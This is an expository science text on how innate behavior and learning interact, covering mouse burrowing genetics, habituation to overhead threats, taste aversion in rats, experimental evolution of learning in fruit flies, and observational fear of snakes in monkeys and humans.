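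In the wild, the burrows of oldfield mice at eight sites averaged 181 centimeters in total length. They were shallower in silty soil but not shorter. To test the mice under equal conditions, Weber and colleagues put each one in an enclosure with 700 kilograms of packed sand for two nights, then made a foam cast of whatever it had dug. The mice had grown up in cages and had never touched sand, but each species dug its own kind of burrow. Bedford and Hoekstra report in *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* (2015) that this holds even after several generations in the laboratory.

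Weber and colleagues mated a female prairie mouse with a male oldfield mouse and got 13 hybrids. All 13 dug escape tunnels, and their entrance tunnels were about as long as an oldfield mouse's, so the oldfield versions of the relevant genes appear to be dominant. The researchers then mated the hybrids with prairie mice to produce 272 *backcross* offspring. At any place in the genome, a backcross mouse has an even chance of inheriting an oldfield copy from its hybrid parent.

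That makes it possible to estimate the number of genetic regions from simple proportions. If a behavior requires an oldfield copy at one region, half the backcross mice should show it. If it requires oldfield copies at three regions on different chromosomes, the share should be

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛, or 12.5%.

Of the 272 mice, 46% dug an escape tunnel and 13% dug an entrance tunnel as long as an oldfield mouse's. The two traits were only weakly correlated, so some mice inherited one without the other.

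A search of the genome with 526 markers gave a matching result. Three regions, each on a different chromosome, affected the length of the entrance tunnel, and an oldfield copy at any of them added about 3 centimeters on average. A single region on a fourth chromosome affected the escape tunnel, and mice with an oldfield copy there were 30% more likely to dig one.

These regions are not single genes, and they leave much of the variation unexplained, partly because the same mouse digs differently from one trial to the next. The three length regions together account for about 15% of the variation in entrance-tunnel length among the backcross mice, and the fourth region accounts for about 6% of the variation in escape tunnels. Weber and colleagues estimate that only about 24% of the variation in length is likely to be genetic, so the three regions could explain more than half of the genetic part.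 As with egg-rolling in geese, low heritability does not make the behavior less innate.

The fourth region need not contain a plan for an escape tunnel. According to *Behavioral genetics and genomics*, all *Peromyscus* mice dig with the same rhythmic movements of the head and limbs, but species differ in how they use them. In *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017) found that oldfield mice also start to dig at a younger age than prairie mice. In hybrids, a genetic variant linked to longer adult tunnels affected the age at which a mouse first dug a burrow. This variant may work by changing motivation, since a mouse with a stronger urge to dig would start earlier and dig for longer. As with *fruitless* in the fly, a small genetic change can have a specific result because the animal already has the rest of the behavior.

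### Learning not to flee

A mouse that ran from every shadow would have little time to eat. Mice can learn that a dark disk overhead is harmless, but they learn slowly if they have somewhere to hide. Mederos and colleagues found that mice with a shelter often kept fleeing from the disk over several sessions. A mouse that flees each time has little chance to discover that nothing would have happened if it had stayed.

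Researchers put a barrier between mice and a shelter and showed the mice disks of gradually increasing contrast. When the researchers removed the barrier, the mice rarely fled, even from a fully black disk.

Mederos and colleagues then tested which parts of the brain this learning depends on. When they silenced visual areas at the back and side of the cortex during training, the mice kept fleeing. Mice that had already been trained still ignored the disk with the same areas silenced, so they needed these areas to learn the new behavior but not to keep it.

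The memory seems to be stored below the cortex, in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a group of mostly inhibitory neurons that receives signals from the eye and the cortex. The vLGN can block escape by inhibiting the superior colliculus. When Mederos and colleagues silenced it in trained mice, the mice fled from the disk again, but they went back to ignoring the disk once the silencing stopped.

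That result alone does not show that the memory is stored in the vLGN, because the vLGN restrains escape in untrained mice too. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl et al., 2021), suppressing it raised the chance of fleeing a faint disk from 37% to 82%. Mederos and colleagues have more specific evidence. When they destroyed only the vLGN neurons that receive input from the relevant visual areas, the mice learned poorly. In normal mice, those neurons responded more strongly to the disk after training, even without input from the cortex.

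Before training, other inhibitory neurons inhibit the vLGN cells. During training, the vLGN releases endocannabinoids, the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals, which weaken that inhibition for a long time. The vLGN cells then respond more to the disk and suppress the colliculus. Mice did not learn if a drug blocked endocannabinoid production in the vLGN during training. A drug that mimicked endocannabinoids there made mice stop fleeing without any training.

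The title *Overwriting an instinct* is a little misleading, because the original circuit survives and mice escape as if untrained as soon as the vLGN becomes inactive. Other kinds of training may depend on other parts of the brain. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses* reports that mice can lose the response to a looming disk and later recover it, and that both changes rely on the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

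Lighting also affects this learning. Reinhard and colleagues found that oldfield mice soon stopped reacting to repeated disks in bright light but took much longer in dim light.

### The hawk and the goose

*Habituation*, the decline of a response to something that keeps appearing without consequence, also explains a result once famous as an example of innate knowledge. In the 1930s Lorenz and Tinbergen pulled a cardboard silhouette on a line over young birds. It had wings, a short projection at one end and a long one at the other, so it looked like a hawk with a short neck and long tail when it moved one way, and like a goose with a long neck and short tail when it moved the other way. The birds showed alarm at the hawk but not at the goose. Many readers took this to mean that birds hatch knowing what a hawk looks like, much as others have supposed that primates are born afraid of snakes.

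The Austrian ethologist Wolfgang Schleidt tested the claim again with free-ranging geese, ducks and turkeys. According to Wikipedia's *Hawk/goose effect*, the birds feared the models whatever their shape, and their fear faded over repeated trials. Schleidt's explanation was selective habituation. Geese and ducks fly over a farm or pond every day and hawks seldom do, so a young bird stops reacting to long-necked shapes sooner than to short-necked ones. In 1961 he went on to test turkeys that had never seen anything fly overhead, so earlier exposure could not affect the result. He returned to the subject in *The hawk/goose story* (2011), written with Shalter and Moura-Neto.

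On this account, a bird needs only a general alarm at things passing overhead and the ability to get used to the common ones. The resulting fear looks specific to hawks, and it suits local conditions better than a fixed picture of a hawk would, because the harmless birds differ from place to place. Some later experiments found more fear of a hawk silhouette than of a circle, a triangle or a generalized bird, but the size of the difference varied with the species and with what the birds had already seen. Some birds could therefore still have a weak innate bias toward fearing the hawk's shape, but Lorenz and Tinbergen's experiment is not good evidence for one.

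## Taste aversion in rats and the evolution of prepared learning

A mouse inherits its response to a looming hawk, but a rat has to learn which foods make it sick because it could not inherit a response to every food that might poison it. Experiments in the 1960s showed that rats readily connect sickness with a taste but hardly ever with a sight or a sound. Psychologists call this *prepared learning*, in which a species learns some associations more readily than others because of its evolutionary history.

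### Garcia and Koelling's experiment

The psychologist John Garcia came across the effect while studying low doses of radiation. Domjan (2015) recounts in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* that the radiation seemed to do little to rats except make them drink less in the radiation chamber, where the water bottles were plastic. They drank normally in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste. When he flavored the water in the chamber with saccharin, a sweetener, the rats cut back much more.

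In 1966 Garcia and Robert Koelling tested whether the kind of signal mattered. Rats drank saccharin-flavored water from a spout, and their licks also set off a light and a noise. Some rats then became ill from radiation or a lithium injection, while others received a shock to the feet. After several rounds, Garcia and Koelling tested the taste separately from the light and noise.

| Signal | After sickness | After foot shock |
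|---|---|---|
| Sweet taste | strong aversion | weak aversion |
| Light and noise | weak aversion | strong aversion |

The design is strong because the cue that rats learned about better depended on the punishment. If tastes were simply easier to notice, rats should have learned about the taste better with both sickness and shock. Sickness should have worked better than shock with both cues if it were just a harsher punishment.

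Garcia and Koelling's result was hard to reconcile with general-process theory, the view that the laws of learning are the same for all animals, signals and consequences. If that were true, researchers could discover the laws by studying any convenient case, such as a rat pressing a lever for food. The psychologist Gregory Kimble asserted in 1956 that almost anything an animal can do can be conditioned to anything it can perceive (quoted in a Macmillan textbook). Garcia (1981) later complained that several journals had rejected the paper he wrote with Koelling. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and the rats associated shock with the size and sickness with the taste.

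Garcia also found that rats can learn to avoid a taste when the sickness comes hours later. In most other kinds of conditioning, a delay that long prevents learning. Domjan thinks the selectivity weakened the general theory more than the delay did. Defenders of the theory could treat learning over four to six hours as an oddity of taste, but the selectivity experiment used ordinary signals and punishments, and whether the rats learned depended only on which signal was paired with which punishment.

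### Ruling out other explanations

The original experiment had no control groups, so it did not rule out that the rats had learned no association at all. A rat that has just had a shock might be jumpy about lights and noises in general, and a queasy rat might be wary of any flavor. Domjan and Van Miller found both effects in 1981. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, and an unfamiliar taste 35 minutes after a lithium injection. But the effect of shock disappeared within five minutes and the effect of lithium within six hours.

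Miller and Domjan then trained rats with a single pairing. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, and then received either a shock or lithium, which made it sick. The next day it received the other treatment. Four days later, rats almost completely avoided the light if it had been paired with shock and the taste if it had been paired with sickness. They showed no sign of associating the light with sickness or the taste with shock.

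Rats might still learn the bias from experience, since every meal gives them a taste followed by feelings in the gut. Domjan and his colleagues tested this on newborn pups. Because the pups can't see or hear, the researchers replaced the light and noise with the feel of smooth cardboard. At both one and five days old, pups that became sick avoided the taste but not the cardboard, and pups that received a shock did the opposite. The bias is therefore innate in the sense used here, unless rats learn it before birth, which seems far-fetched.

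The evidence for the full pattern is good but comes from few experiments. Domjan counted about 3,000 published reports on taste aversion as of 2009, but fewer than a dozen studies that tested both kinds of signal with both kinds of punishment.

### Preparedness

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman used Garcia's results to argue that general laws of learning might not exist. He proposed that associations lie on a continuum, according to how much experience an animal needs to learn them. A rat is *prepared* to connect taste with sickness, and may do so after only one meal. It is *contraprepared* to connect a light with sickness, and may not learn to even after many trials. *Unprepared* associations lie in between, and the rat learns them with ordinary practice. Seligman later applied the idea to human phobias, such as the fear of snakes.

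Under different conditions, other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock, so a continuum fits the evidence better than an absolute barrier. But the concept of preparedness risks becoming circular. If the only evidence that evolution prepared an animal to learn something is that the animal learns it quickly, preparedness doesn't explain the quick learning. To avoid this, researchers need to know which associations were useful to the animal's ancestors, which is mostly guesswork for wild species.

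### How a taste can wait for hours

Selectivity may partly explain how rats can link a taste to sickness that comes hours later. A rat sees and hears a great deal in the hours after a meal, but it may taste nothing else. If only tastes can become linked to sickness, the last unfamiliar taste has few competitors, however long ago it was. Selectivity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Domjan's one-day-old pups already had the selective bias, but they learned to avoid saccharin only if the lithium came immediately, not after 30 or 90 minutes. The ability to bridge a delay develops later, at about the same time as other forms of short-term memory.

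More recent work in mice suggests how the brain links a flavor to sickness that begins hours later. In 2025 Christopher Zimmerman and colleagues at Princeton recorded from neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, after mice had drunk something with a new flavor. When they later stimulated hindbrain neurons that signal sickness, the amygdala neurons that had responded to the flavor became active again. The more strongly a neuron was reactivated, the more strongly it responded to the flavor in a later test. The sickness signal can therefore reactivate the brain's representation of the flavor, which doesn't have to stay active for hours. Mice learn this way about new flavors but not familiar ones, which makes sense because a food that has been safe many times is unlikely to have caused the sickness.

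### When a fixed response beats learning

Whether natural selection should favor learning or an innate response depends partly on when the environment changes. David Stephens, an American behavioral ecologist, pointed out in 1991 that change between generations has a different effect from change within a lifetime, so the common claim among biologists that learning is useful in a changing world is too vague. An inherited preference is often wrong if the best food differs from one generation to the next, but learning is little help if the best food changes every hour, because whatever an animal learns is soon out of date.

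Two quantities capture the difference. *Fixity* (*f*) is how often the same action is best across generations, and *reliability* (*r*) is how often an animal's experience correctly indicates the best action now. Suppose that an animal chooses between two actions and gains 1 for the better one and 0 for the other. An animal that always performs the action that has usually been best is right in a share *f* of generations, so

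average payoff of a fixed response = *f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × 0 = *f*.

An animal that follows its experience is right with probability *r*, but pays a cost *c* in time, energy and early mistakes:

average payoff of learning = *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 0 − *c* = *r* − *c*.

Learning therefore wins when

*r* − *c* > *f*.

Suppose an insect can lay its eggs on either of two plants, one of which is the better host in 60% of generations. If tasting the plants identifies the better one 90% of the time and learning reduces fitness by 0.1, a learner's fitness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an insect with a fixed preference, so selection favors learning.

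Now suppose that one plant is better in 95% of generations, while the reliability of experience and the penalty for learning stay the same. Learning still yields 0.8, but the fixed preference yields 0.95. The fixed preference would do better even without the penalty, because occasional misleading experiences would cause more mistakes than the inherited preference does.

The same reasoning can explain prepared learning if some kinds of signal are more reliable than others. A rat can infer a good deal about what made it sick from the taste of a recent meal, but almost nothing from a noise during the meal. If it gave both equal weight, it would often misidentify the cause.

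### Testing the idea in evolving flies

Nobody can measure fixity and reliability over a wild species' past. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, add that "change" means different things in different models, which makes the models hard to compare with nature. Researchers can get around this by setting the conditions themselves and watching fruit flies evolve, since a generation can take as little as two weeks.

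Dunlap and Stephens (2009) took this approach in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*. Aimee Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes an experiment that varied both the fixity of the best action and the reliability of experience over 30 generations. Whether the flies evolved to learn depended on the combination of the two, as the condition predicts. Low fixity alone is not enough, because learning is useless if experience predicts the best action no better than chance.

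The two researchers then tested prepared learning itself, in a study published in 2014. Flies chose between egg-laying sites that differed in smell and color, and quinine, a bitter chemical, marked the site to avoid. As the blog post *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016) explains, color was the better guide to the quinine in some of these artificial worlds and odor was the better guide in others. After 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue had been reliable for their population than about the other cue.

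Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis news site that earlier explanations of prepared learning were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking." The experiment avoids this circularity because she and Stephens knew which associations had been useful and predicted the bias in advance. It shows that prepared learning can evolve when associations are reliable, but not that it evolved this way in rats. The laboratory lost its evolved fly populations during the pandemic shutdown, according to its page *experimental evolution of cognition*, so there will be no further tests on them.

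### Breeding better learners, and what it costs

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki had already shown in 2002 that flies can evolve to learn better in general. Mery (2003) describes the experiment in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*. In each generation, about 150 flies from each of eight populations could lay eggs on a dish made with orange juice or one made with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one dish also contained quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. The flies then received fresh dishes without quinine for two more three-hour periods. Mery bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last period on the juice that had not contained quinine. The juice paired with quinine alternated between generations, so fixity was 0.5 and reliability was close to 1, which strongly favors learning. Eight control populations had the same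 choice of juices but never encountered quinine.

At the start, the quinine had no detectable effect on where flies later laid their eggs. By generation 15, flies from the selected populations consistently avoided the juice that had been bitter. The published results cover 51 generations, but most of the improvement came in the first 20. Selection stopped for a few generations after an accidental insecticide poisoning killed some populations, and progress was slower afterward.

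The control flies could learn too, but they needed more training. Selected flies changed their preference after 45 minutes with a bitter juice, while controls took 135 minutes to learn about pineapple and 225 to learn about orange. Selected flies also still remembered after three hours, when the controls had forgotten. Without training, both laid the same share of their eggs on orange, so selection had changed their learning but not their innate preference.

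Selected flies learned better about apple and tomato as well as these two juices. Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that they were also better at learning that an odor in the air would be followed by violent shaking. This contrasts with the narrow bias that Dunlap and Stephens produced. A likely reason is that Mery's flies gained from any improvement in learning from unpleasant experiences, while Dunlap and Stephens's flies could do better by relying on one sense more than the other.

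Flies can become better learners in about 20 generations, but they haven't done so in the wild, perhaps because the ability has drawbacks even when a fly never uses it. When control larvae competed for scarce food with a standard laboratory strain, they made up about 80% of the survivors. Larvae from populations selected for learning made up only about 55% against the same strain. With plenty of food there was no difference. Selected females also lived 15% shorter lives than controls, and selected males 10% shorter. Conversely, *Learning ability and longevity* reports that flies other researchers had bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Using the ability has a drawback too, since Mery found that flies given a learning task every day laid fewer eggs. Kawecki suspects that the disadvantage to larvae matters most in nature, because wild flies seldom live long enough to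 grow old.

### How learning can speed up or slow down the evolution of instinct

Learning can also affect which innate responses evolve. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and others proposed that animals in new surroundings might first survive by learning, and that natural selection might later make the same behavior innate. This is now called the *Baldwin effect*. Learning keeps the population alive, and animals whose genes happen to bring them closer to the right behavior need less learning and leave more offspring. The behavior can therefore become innate without offspring inheriting what their parents learned.

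Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan illustrated the idea with a simulation in their 1987 paper, *How learning can guide evolution*. Each simulated animal's brain had 20 connections that could each be on or off. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, was useful. If genes set every connection, an animal with 19 correct settings did no better than one with none, so selection could not guide the population toward the useful combination.

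Hinton and Nowlan therefore let genes leave some connections undecided. At the start, each gene had a 50% chance of leaving its connection undecided, a 25% chance of setting it correctly and a 25% chance of setting it incorrectly. An animal could try up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections during its life, and the sooner it found the useful combination, the more offspring it had.

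An animal could succeed only if none of its genes was wrong, and the chance of that was (¾)²⁰, or about three in a thousand. If ten of its connections were undecided, it had 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to search and might run out of tries. With only five undecided, it had 32 combinations and would almost certainly succeed early. Each extra correct gene therefore helped, so the correct genes spread and the wrong ones disappeared. But many connections stayed undecided, because an animal that learns very quickly gains little from having the last few connections built in.

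The simulation is deliberately extreme in giving no benefit for being almost right. Mery notes that in models with more general assumptions about fitness, learning speeds up evolution only under quite restricted conditions.

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested the idea with living flies. They used the same two juices, but this time the correct one for laying eggs stayed the same in every generation. It was orange for some populations and pineapple for others. In half the populations of each kind, the flies first encountered quinine in the wrong juice, so they could learn to avoid it. The other flies could rely only on their innate preference.

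The flies began with a slight preference for orange and laid 58% of their eggs on it. After 23 generations of selection for orange without quinine, they laid 72% there. Populations that could learn evolved a weaker innate preference for orange, so learning had slowed the change. The opposite happened with pineapple. The share of eggs laid on it rose from 42% to only 47% in populations that had no chance to learn, but to about 55% in those that could learn, even when the flies tested had never encountered quinine. At generation 46, the difference for pineapple was still clear, but the one for orange was no longer statistically significant.

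Mery and Kawecki suggest that experience has the most influence on flies without a strong preference. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong juice rarely tries the other one, and a fly that strongly prefers the right juice has little left to learn. Suppose two flies have innate preferences of 10% and 20% for the better food, and learning raises these to 12% and 30%. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 18, so selection favors the second fly more strongly. If two others start at 70% and 80% and learning raises them to 85% and 90%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. Kawecki gives a general rule from later theoretical work, that learning speeds up evolution if it raises the fitness of the genetically better animals by a larger proportion than that of the others.

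The results fit this account but do not establish it. The starting points, 42% and 58%, were both close to 50%, and the account does not explain why selection without learning worked so much better for orange than for pineapple. Flies also like to lay eggs where others have laid, so learning may have helped by moving the whole crowd toward pineapple. Kawecki calls the result the first direct demonstration of the Baldwin effect. It shows that learning can help an innate preference evolve, but the preference did not replace the learning, and by the end the flies that had been able to learn were also better learners than the rest.

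Separate evidence suggests that learning can protect genes from selection. In *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025) had female seed beetles search for a patch of clean beans among beans that already carried a competitor's eggs. Beetles that had just been shown clean beans learned the patch's location faster than those shown heavily infested beans or none. Their larvae faced less competition, so even those with harmful mutations were more likely to survive. The researchers estimate that accurate information weakened natural selection by 30%.

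### What the simple model leaves out

In the 2004 experiment the same juice was always correct, so fixity was 1 and learning should have given no advantage, yet it evolved. The condition assumes that the alternative to learning is a perfect fixed response, which the flies did not have. A fly that lays only 42% of its eggs in the right place can gain a lot from learning, at least until a better innate preference evolves.

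Averaging over generations can also be misleading. Suppose that an animal leaves two surviving offspring if it chooses correctly and an average of 0.5 if it does not. A lineage with a fixed response that is right in eight generations out of ten doubles eight times and halves twice, so it grows 64-fold. If learners are also right 80% of the time, but a fifth of them make mistakes in each generation, they average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 offspring. In ten generations they grow by 1.7¹⁰, or about 200-fold. The learners do much better even though they are right no more often, because their errors never affect the whole lineage at once. This advantage disappears if the same experience misleads every learner in a generation.

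The benefit of an action may also depend on what other animals have learned. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) imagine five animals that repeatedly choose between two options, each earning one point for every other animal that chooses differently. If all of them choose at random, they average two points. If one always chooses the same option, the other four learn to choose that option only a third of the time. They still average two points, but the animal that never switches averages 4 × ⅔, or about 2.7. Selection can therefore favor innate biases within a population of learners, even when neither option is better in itself.

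Finally, a mistake can kill an animal before it learns anything. If only a share *s* of animals survive the learning process, selection favors learning when *s* × *r* − *c* > *f*. Suppose reliability *r* is 0.95, fixity *f* is 0.7 and *c* is zero. Selection then favors learning if every animal survives, but if three in ten die, learning yields only 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665 and selection favors the fixed behavior. A mouse may not survive its first encounter with a hawk, but a rat can often survive a small dose of poison. Rats are also wary of unfamiliar flavors before any food has made them sick, and a rat that eats only a little of a new food is more likely to survive and avoid it later if it is poisonous.

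## Fear of snakes in monkeys and humans

Most rhesus monkeys that grow up in laboratories have no innate fear of snakes. Such a fear, like the mouse's response to a looming disk, would seem useful, because rhesus monkeys evolved in India among cobras and many other venomous snakes.

In 1980 the psychologist Susan Mineka and two colleagues compared 10 wild-reared rhesus monkeys with 10 laboratory-reared ones. They placed food behind a real snake or a snake-like object and recorded how willing each monkey was to approach the food and how disturbed it seemed. According to the abstract in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys reacted only mildly.

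The fear was also hard to remove. Eight wild-reared monkeys went through seven sessions of *flooding*, prolonged exposure to the thing an animal fears. They reached for the food sooner as the sessions went on, but only three showed substantial, lasting change in a final test.

Ten monkeys per group is a small sample, and life in the wild differs from life in a laboratory in many ways besides exposure to snakes. Growing up in a cage might have left the laboratory monkeys less able to feel fear of any kind. Later experiments ruled that out by showing that laboratory-raised monkeys became terrified of snakes after watching another monkey react to one.

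### Learning fear by watching

Mineka and her colleague Michael Cook let laboratory-reared monkeys that did not fear snakes watch a wild-reared monkey that did. Most of the observers quickly developed an intense fear of snakes and still had it three months later. In one set of experiments, the observers showed a significant fear after a single session.

Those experiments also suggest how the learning works. At first, the sight of a frightened monkey distressed all the observers, whether or not they could see what had frightened it. In later sessions, only those that could see the snake still showed fear. Another monkey's fear therefore seems to act like the shock in a conditioning experiment. It is unpleasant in itself but soon loses its effect, and by then the observer has learned to fear the snake.

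A monkey that learns to fear snakes by watching a companion avoids the main danger of trial and error, because it never has to touch the snake. But if it could pick up any fear this way, it might also learn to fear harmless things that were nearby when a companion panicked. Cook and Mineka wanted to know whether monkeys learn to fear snakes more readily than harmless things such as flowers. They could not just compare observers who watched a monkey afraid of snakes with observers who watched one afraid of flowers, because the fear of flowers might be weaker, and observers learn more from a more frightened companion.

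### The spliced videotapes

For *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) filmed two monkeys reacting with extreme fear to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the videotapes to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers, so that the two versions differed only in the object the monkey appeared to fear.

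The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys between 4 and 11 years old, with no previous experience of snakes or flowers. One group watched the models fear the toy snakes, and the other group watched them fear the flowers. Both groups also saw the models reach calmly over wooden blocks. There were 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Each session had two tapes, and each tape had six one-minute scenes of fear, so every observer had the chance to watch

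12 × 2 × 6 = 144 minutes

of a terrified monkey.

Cook and Mineka tested the observers before the first session and after the last. They put a toy snake, flowers or a block in an open plastic box, with a piece of food on a ledge behind it. They measured fear by how long the monkey took to reach over the object for the food, up to 60 seconds, and by a disturbance score based on 12 behaviors, such as grimacing, clutching the cage and retreating to the back. They divided each minute into three 20-second intervals and gave one point for each behavior that occurred in an interval, so the highest possible score was 36.

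Before watching the tapes, both groups of monkeys reached quickly over everything and showed little disturbance. Afterward, the monkeys that had watched another monkey fear snakes took significantly longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block, and the toy snake disturbed them more. The monkeys that had watched more than two hours of film in which a monkey seemed terrified of flowers still reached over the flowers as readily as over the blocks.

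Monkeys could notice the flowers and learn about them, but they did not learn to fear them. To a human eye, at least, the flowers were brighter and more striking than the snakes. In a control experiment, Cook and Mineka used the same videotaped flowers and made either snakes or flowers signal food. Monkeys learned at fairly similar rates in both cases. As with Garcia and Koelling's rats, what the monkeys learned about a signal depended on what followed it.

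The second experiment in the 1989 paper used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, with 20 laboratory-reared observers. This time every observer saw both toys. In one version of the tapes, the models feared the crocodile and reached calmly over the rabbit, and in the other they did the reverse.

| What the model feared | Observers' fear of it afterward | Observers' fear of the other object |
|---|---|---|
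| Toy snakes | yes | not tested |
| Flowers | no | not tested |
| Toy crocodile | yes | no (rabbit) |
| Toy rabbit | no | no (crocodile) |

The monkeys that watched a model fear the rabbit were slightly less disturbed by the rabbit at the end than at the beginning. They were also indifferent to the crocodile, which they had seen on the same tapes as the frightened model. If scenes of fear simply made monkeys nervous about anything reptilian, these observers should have become afraid of the crocodile.

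The crocodile result also partly addresses a possible flaw in the editing. All the fear on the tapes was originally a reaction to snakes, so if monkeys react to snakes in a distinctive way, the reaction may not have seemed to fit the flowers. But the crocodile was also edited in, and observers still learned to fear it. A stricter test would use film of monkeys reacting to something other than a reptile.

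### How far the monkey evidence goes

The experiments were carefully designed but small. All the observers lived in one laboratory, each group had only about ten monkeys, and every observer that saw fear saw it in the same two models. The experiments used only one toy crocodile and one toy rabbit, so an odd feature of either toy could have affected the result. The last test came two to five days after the final session. Cook and Mineka also tested the monkeys from the first experiment in a different apparatus, where some results fell just short of statistical significance.

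In an earlier experiment of theirs, 13 monkeys watched models fear flowers and stay calm with snakes, and two of the 13 came to fear snakes anyway. The researchers suspected that some fear had spread between the snake and flower scenes because they followed each other too closely. They used simpler tapes in the 1989 snake experiment partly for this reason.

There is less evidence for the evolutionary explanation than for the learning itself. Cook and Mineka acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of snakes preying on rhesus monkeys, and even less of crocodiles doing so. They proposed testing primates that evolved without predatory snakes, which should lack the bias if the explanation is right. They also suggested testing monkeys with turtles, which are reptiles that monkeys have no reason to fear.

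Still, the laboratory monkeys had a great advantage over human subjects because they had never encountered snakes or heard stories about them. Nearly everyone has heard that snakes are dangerous before taking part in an experiment, so a human bias against snakes could come from stories.

### The fear module

In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (2001), Mineka and the Swedish psychologist Arne Öhman combined the monkey results with decades of research on people. They proposed that mammals have an evolved *fear module*, a partly independent brain system that sets off defensive behavior and learns what to fear. They described it as having four characteristics.

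- *Selectivity*: the module responds most readily to things that threatened the species' ancestors, and connects them most easily with harm. An animal can learn to fear other things, but the learning is slower or fades sooner.
- *Automaticity*: a threatening sight can activate the module before the person is aware of having seen it.
- *Encapsulation*: once active, the module tends to run its course, and conscious thought has little influence on it. A person with a phobia can know that a snake is harmless and still be afraid.
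- *A dedicated circuit*: the module depends on pathways centered on the amygdala, which receives signals from the cortex and thalamus and acts on deeper regions that control fear behavior.

Automaticity alone would prove little, because people can make almost any skill automatic with enough practice. Öhman and Mineka compare the four characteristics to the symptoms of a disease, which can together make a strong case for a diagnosis even though no single one is enough.

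The proposal is meant to explain why people so often have phobias of snakes and heights and so rarely of guns or motorcycles, which are more likely to kill them today. In studies of 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland, raters judged how dangerous the object of each phobia would have been to people before modern technology. Most phobias scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for danger. However, the raters had to guess at ancient dangers, and another research group that used a different method reached somewhat different conclusions.

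The fear module is a form of prepared learning, so it does not imply that monkeys or people are born afraid of snakes.

### Whether a fear of snakes lasts longer in people

Much of the human evidence comes from experiments on *extinction*, the decline of a learned response when the signal is no longer followed by anything unpleasant. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* uses the usual method. People look at pictures of snakes or spiders and of flowers or mushrooms, and receive a mild electric shock with some of them. The researchers measure skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Then they stop the shocks and see how long the response to each picture lasts. If evolution prepared people to fear snakes, the response to snakes should outlast the response to flowers.

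Öhman's laboratory reported this result repeatedly between 1975 and 1981, but other laboratories often failed to find it. In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 32 experiments with 1,887 participants. Only 10 supported the prediction, and the reviewers concluded that preparedness does not explain the origin of phobias.

Counting successes and failures can be misleading when studies are small. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, reanalyzed the same set, corrected some of the coding, and counted 11 positive results in 26 tests. The total is lower mainly because six experiments by one group shared a single test. If there were no effect and researchers reported everything, about 5% of the tests, or one or two of the 26, should have been positive by chance. Selective reporting could raise that number, but it would tend to produce many results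 that only just reached significance. Del Giudice found more very strong results than selective reporting alone would explain.

The effect is probably small, however. Across all the studies, Del Giudice estimates that whether a picture showed a snake or spider accounted for about 3.5% of the relevant variation in how well the learned response lasted. Without the studies from Öhman's group, the estimate falls to 1.2%. A study would need between 100 and 230 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, depending on how closely each person's responses to different pictures agree. The median study had 54, which gives a 27% to 54% chance, so about half or more of such studies should miss the effect even if it is real.

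Other experiments tested encapsulation by telling participants that no more shocks were coming. If conscious knowledge doesn't affect the fear module, this should reduce fear of a flower but not of a snake. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *“Prepared” fear or socio-cultural learning*, compared snakes and spiders with pointed guns, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to fear them. One of their experiments gave inconclusive evidence that fear of snakes and spiders persisted after the instruction. But when they compared the two kinds of threat directly, the instruction reduced both fears, with no difference between them.

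A bias toward slow extinction may not be specific to threats. *Affective and computational determinants of threat extinction biases* (Stussi, 2025) pooled four experiments in which 247 participants learned to associate pictures with shocks. The pictures were threatening, pleasant (such as baby faces, happy faces or erotic images) or neutral. After the shocks stopped, the learned response lasted longer for threatening and pleasant pictures than for neutral ones, and the difference was almost exactly the same for both.

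Stussi fitted several mathematical models of learning to the responses. The best one assumes that a person has an expectation of shock between 0 and 1 for each picture, and updates it after every trial:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation).

The outcome is 1 if a shock comes and 0 if it does not. The model has separate learning rates for unexpected shocks and for the unexpected absence of a shock. The rate for shocks did not differ between kinds of picture, but the rate for their absence was lower for threatening and pleasant pictures.

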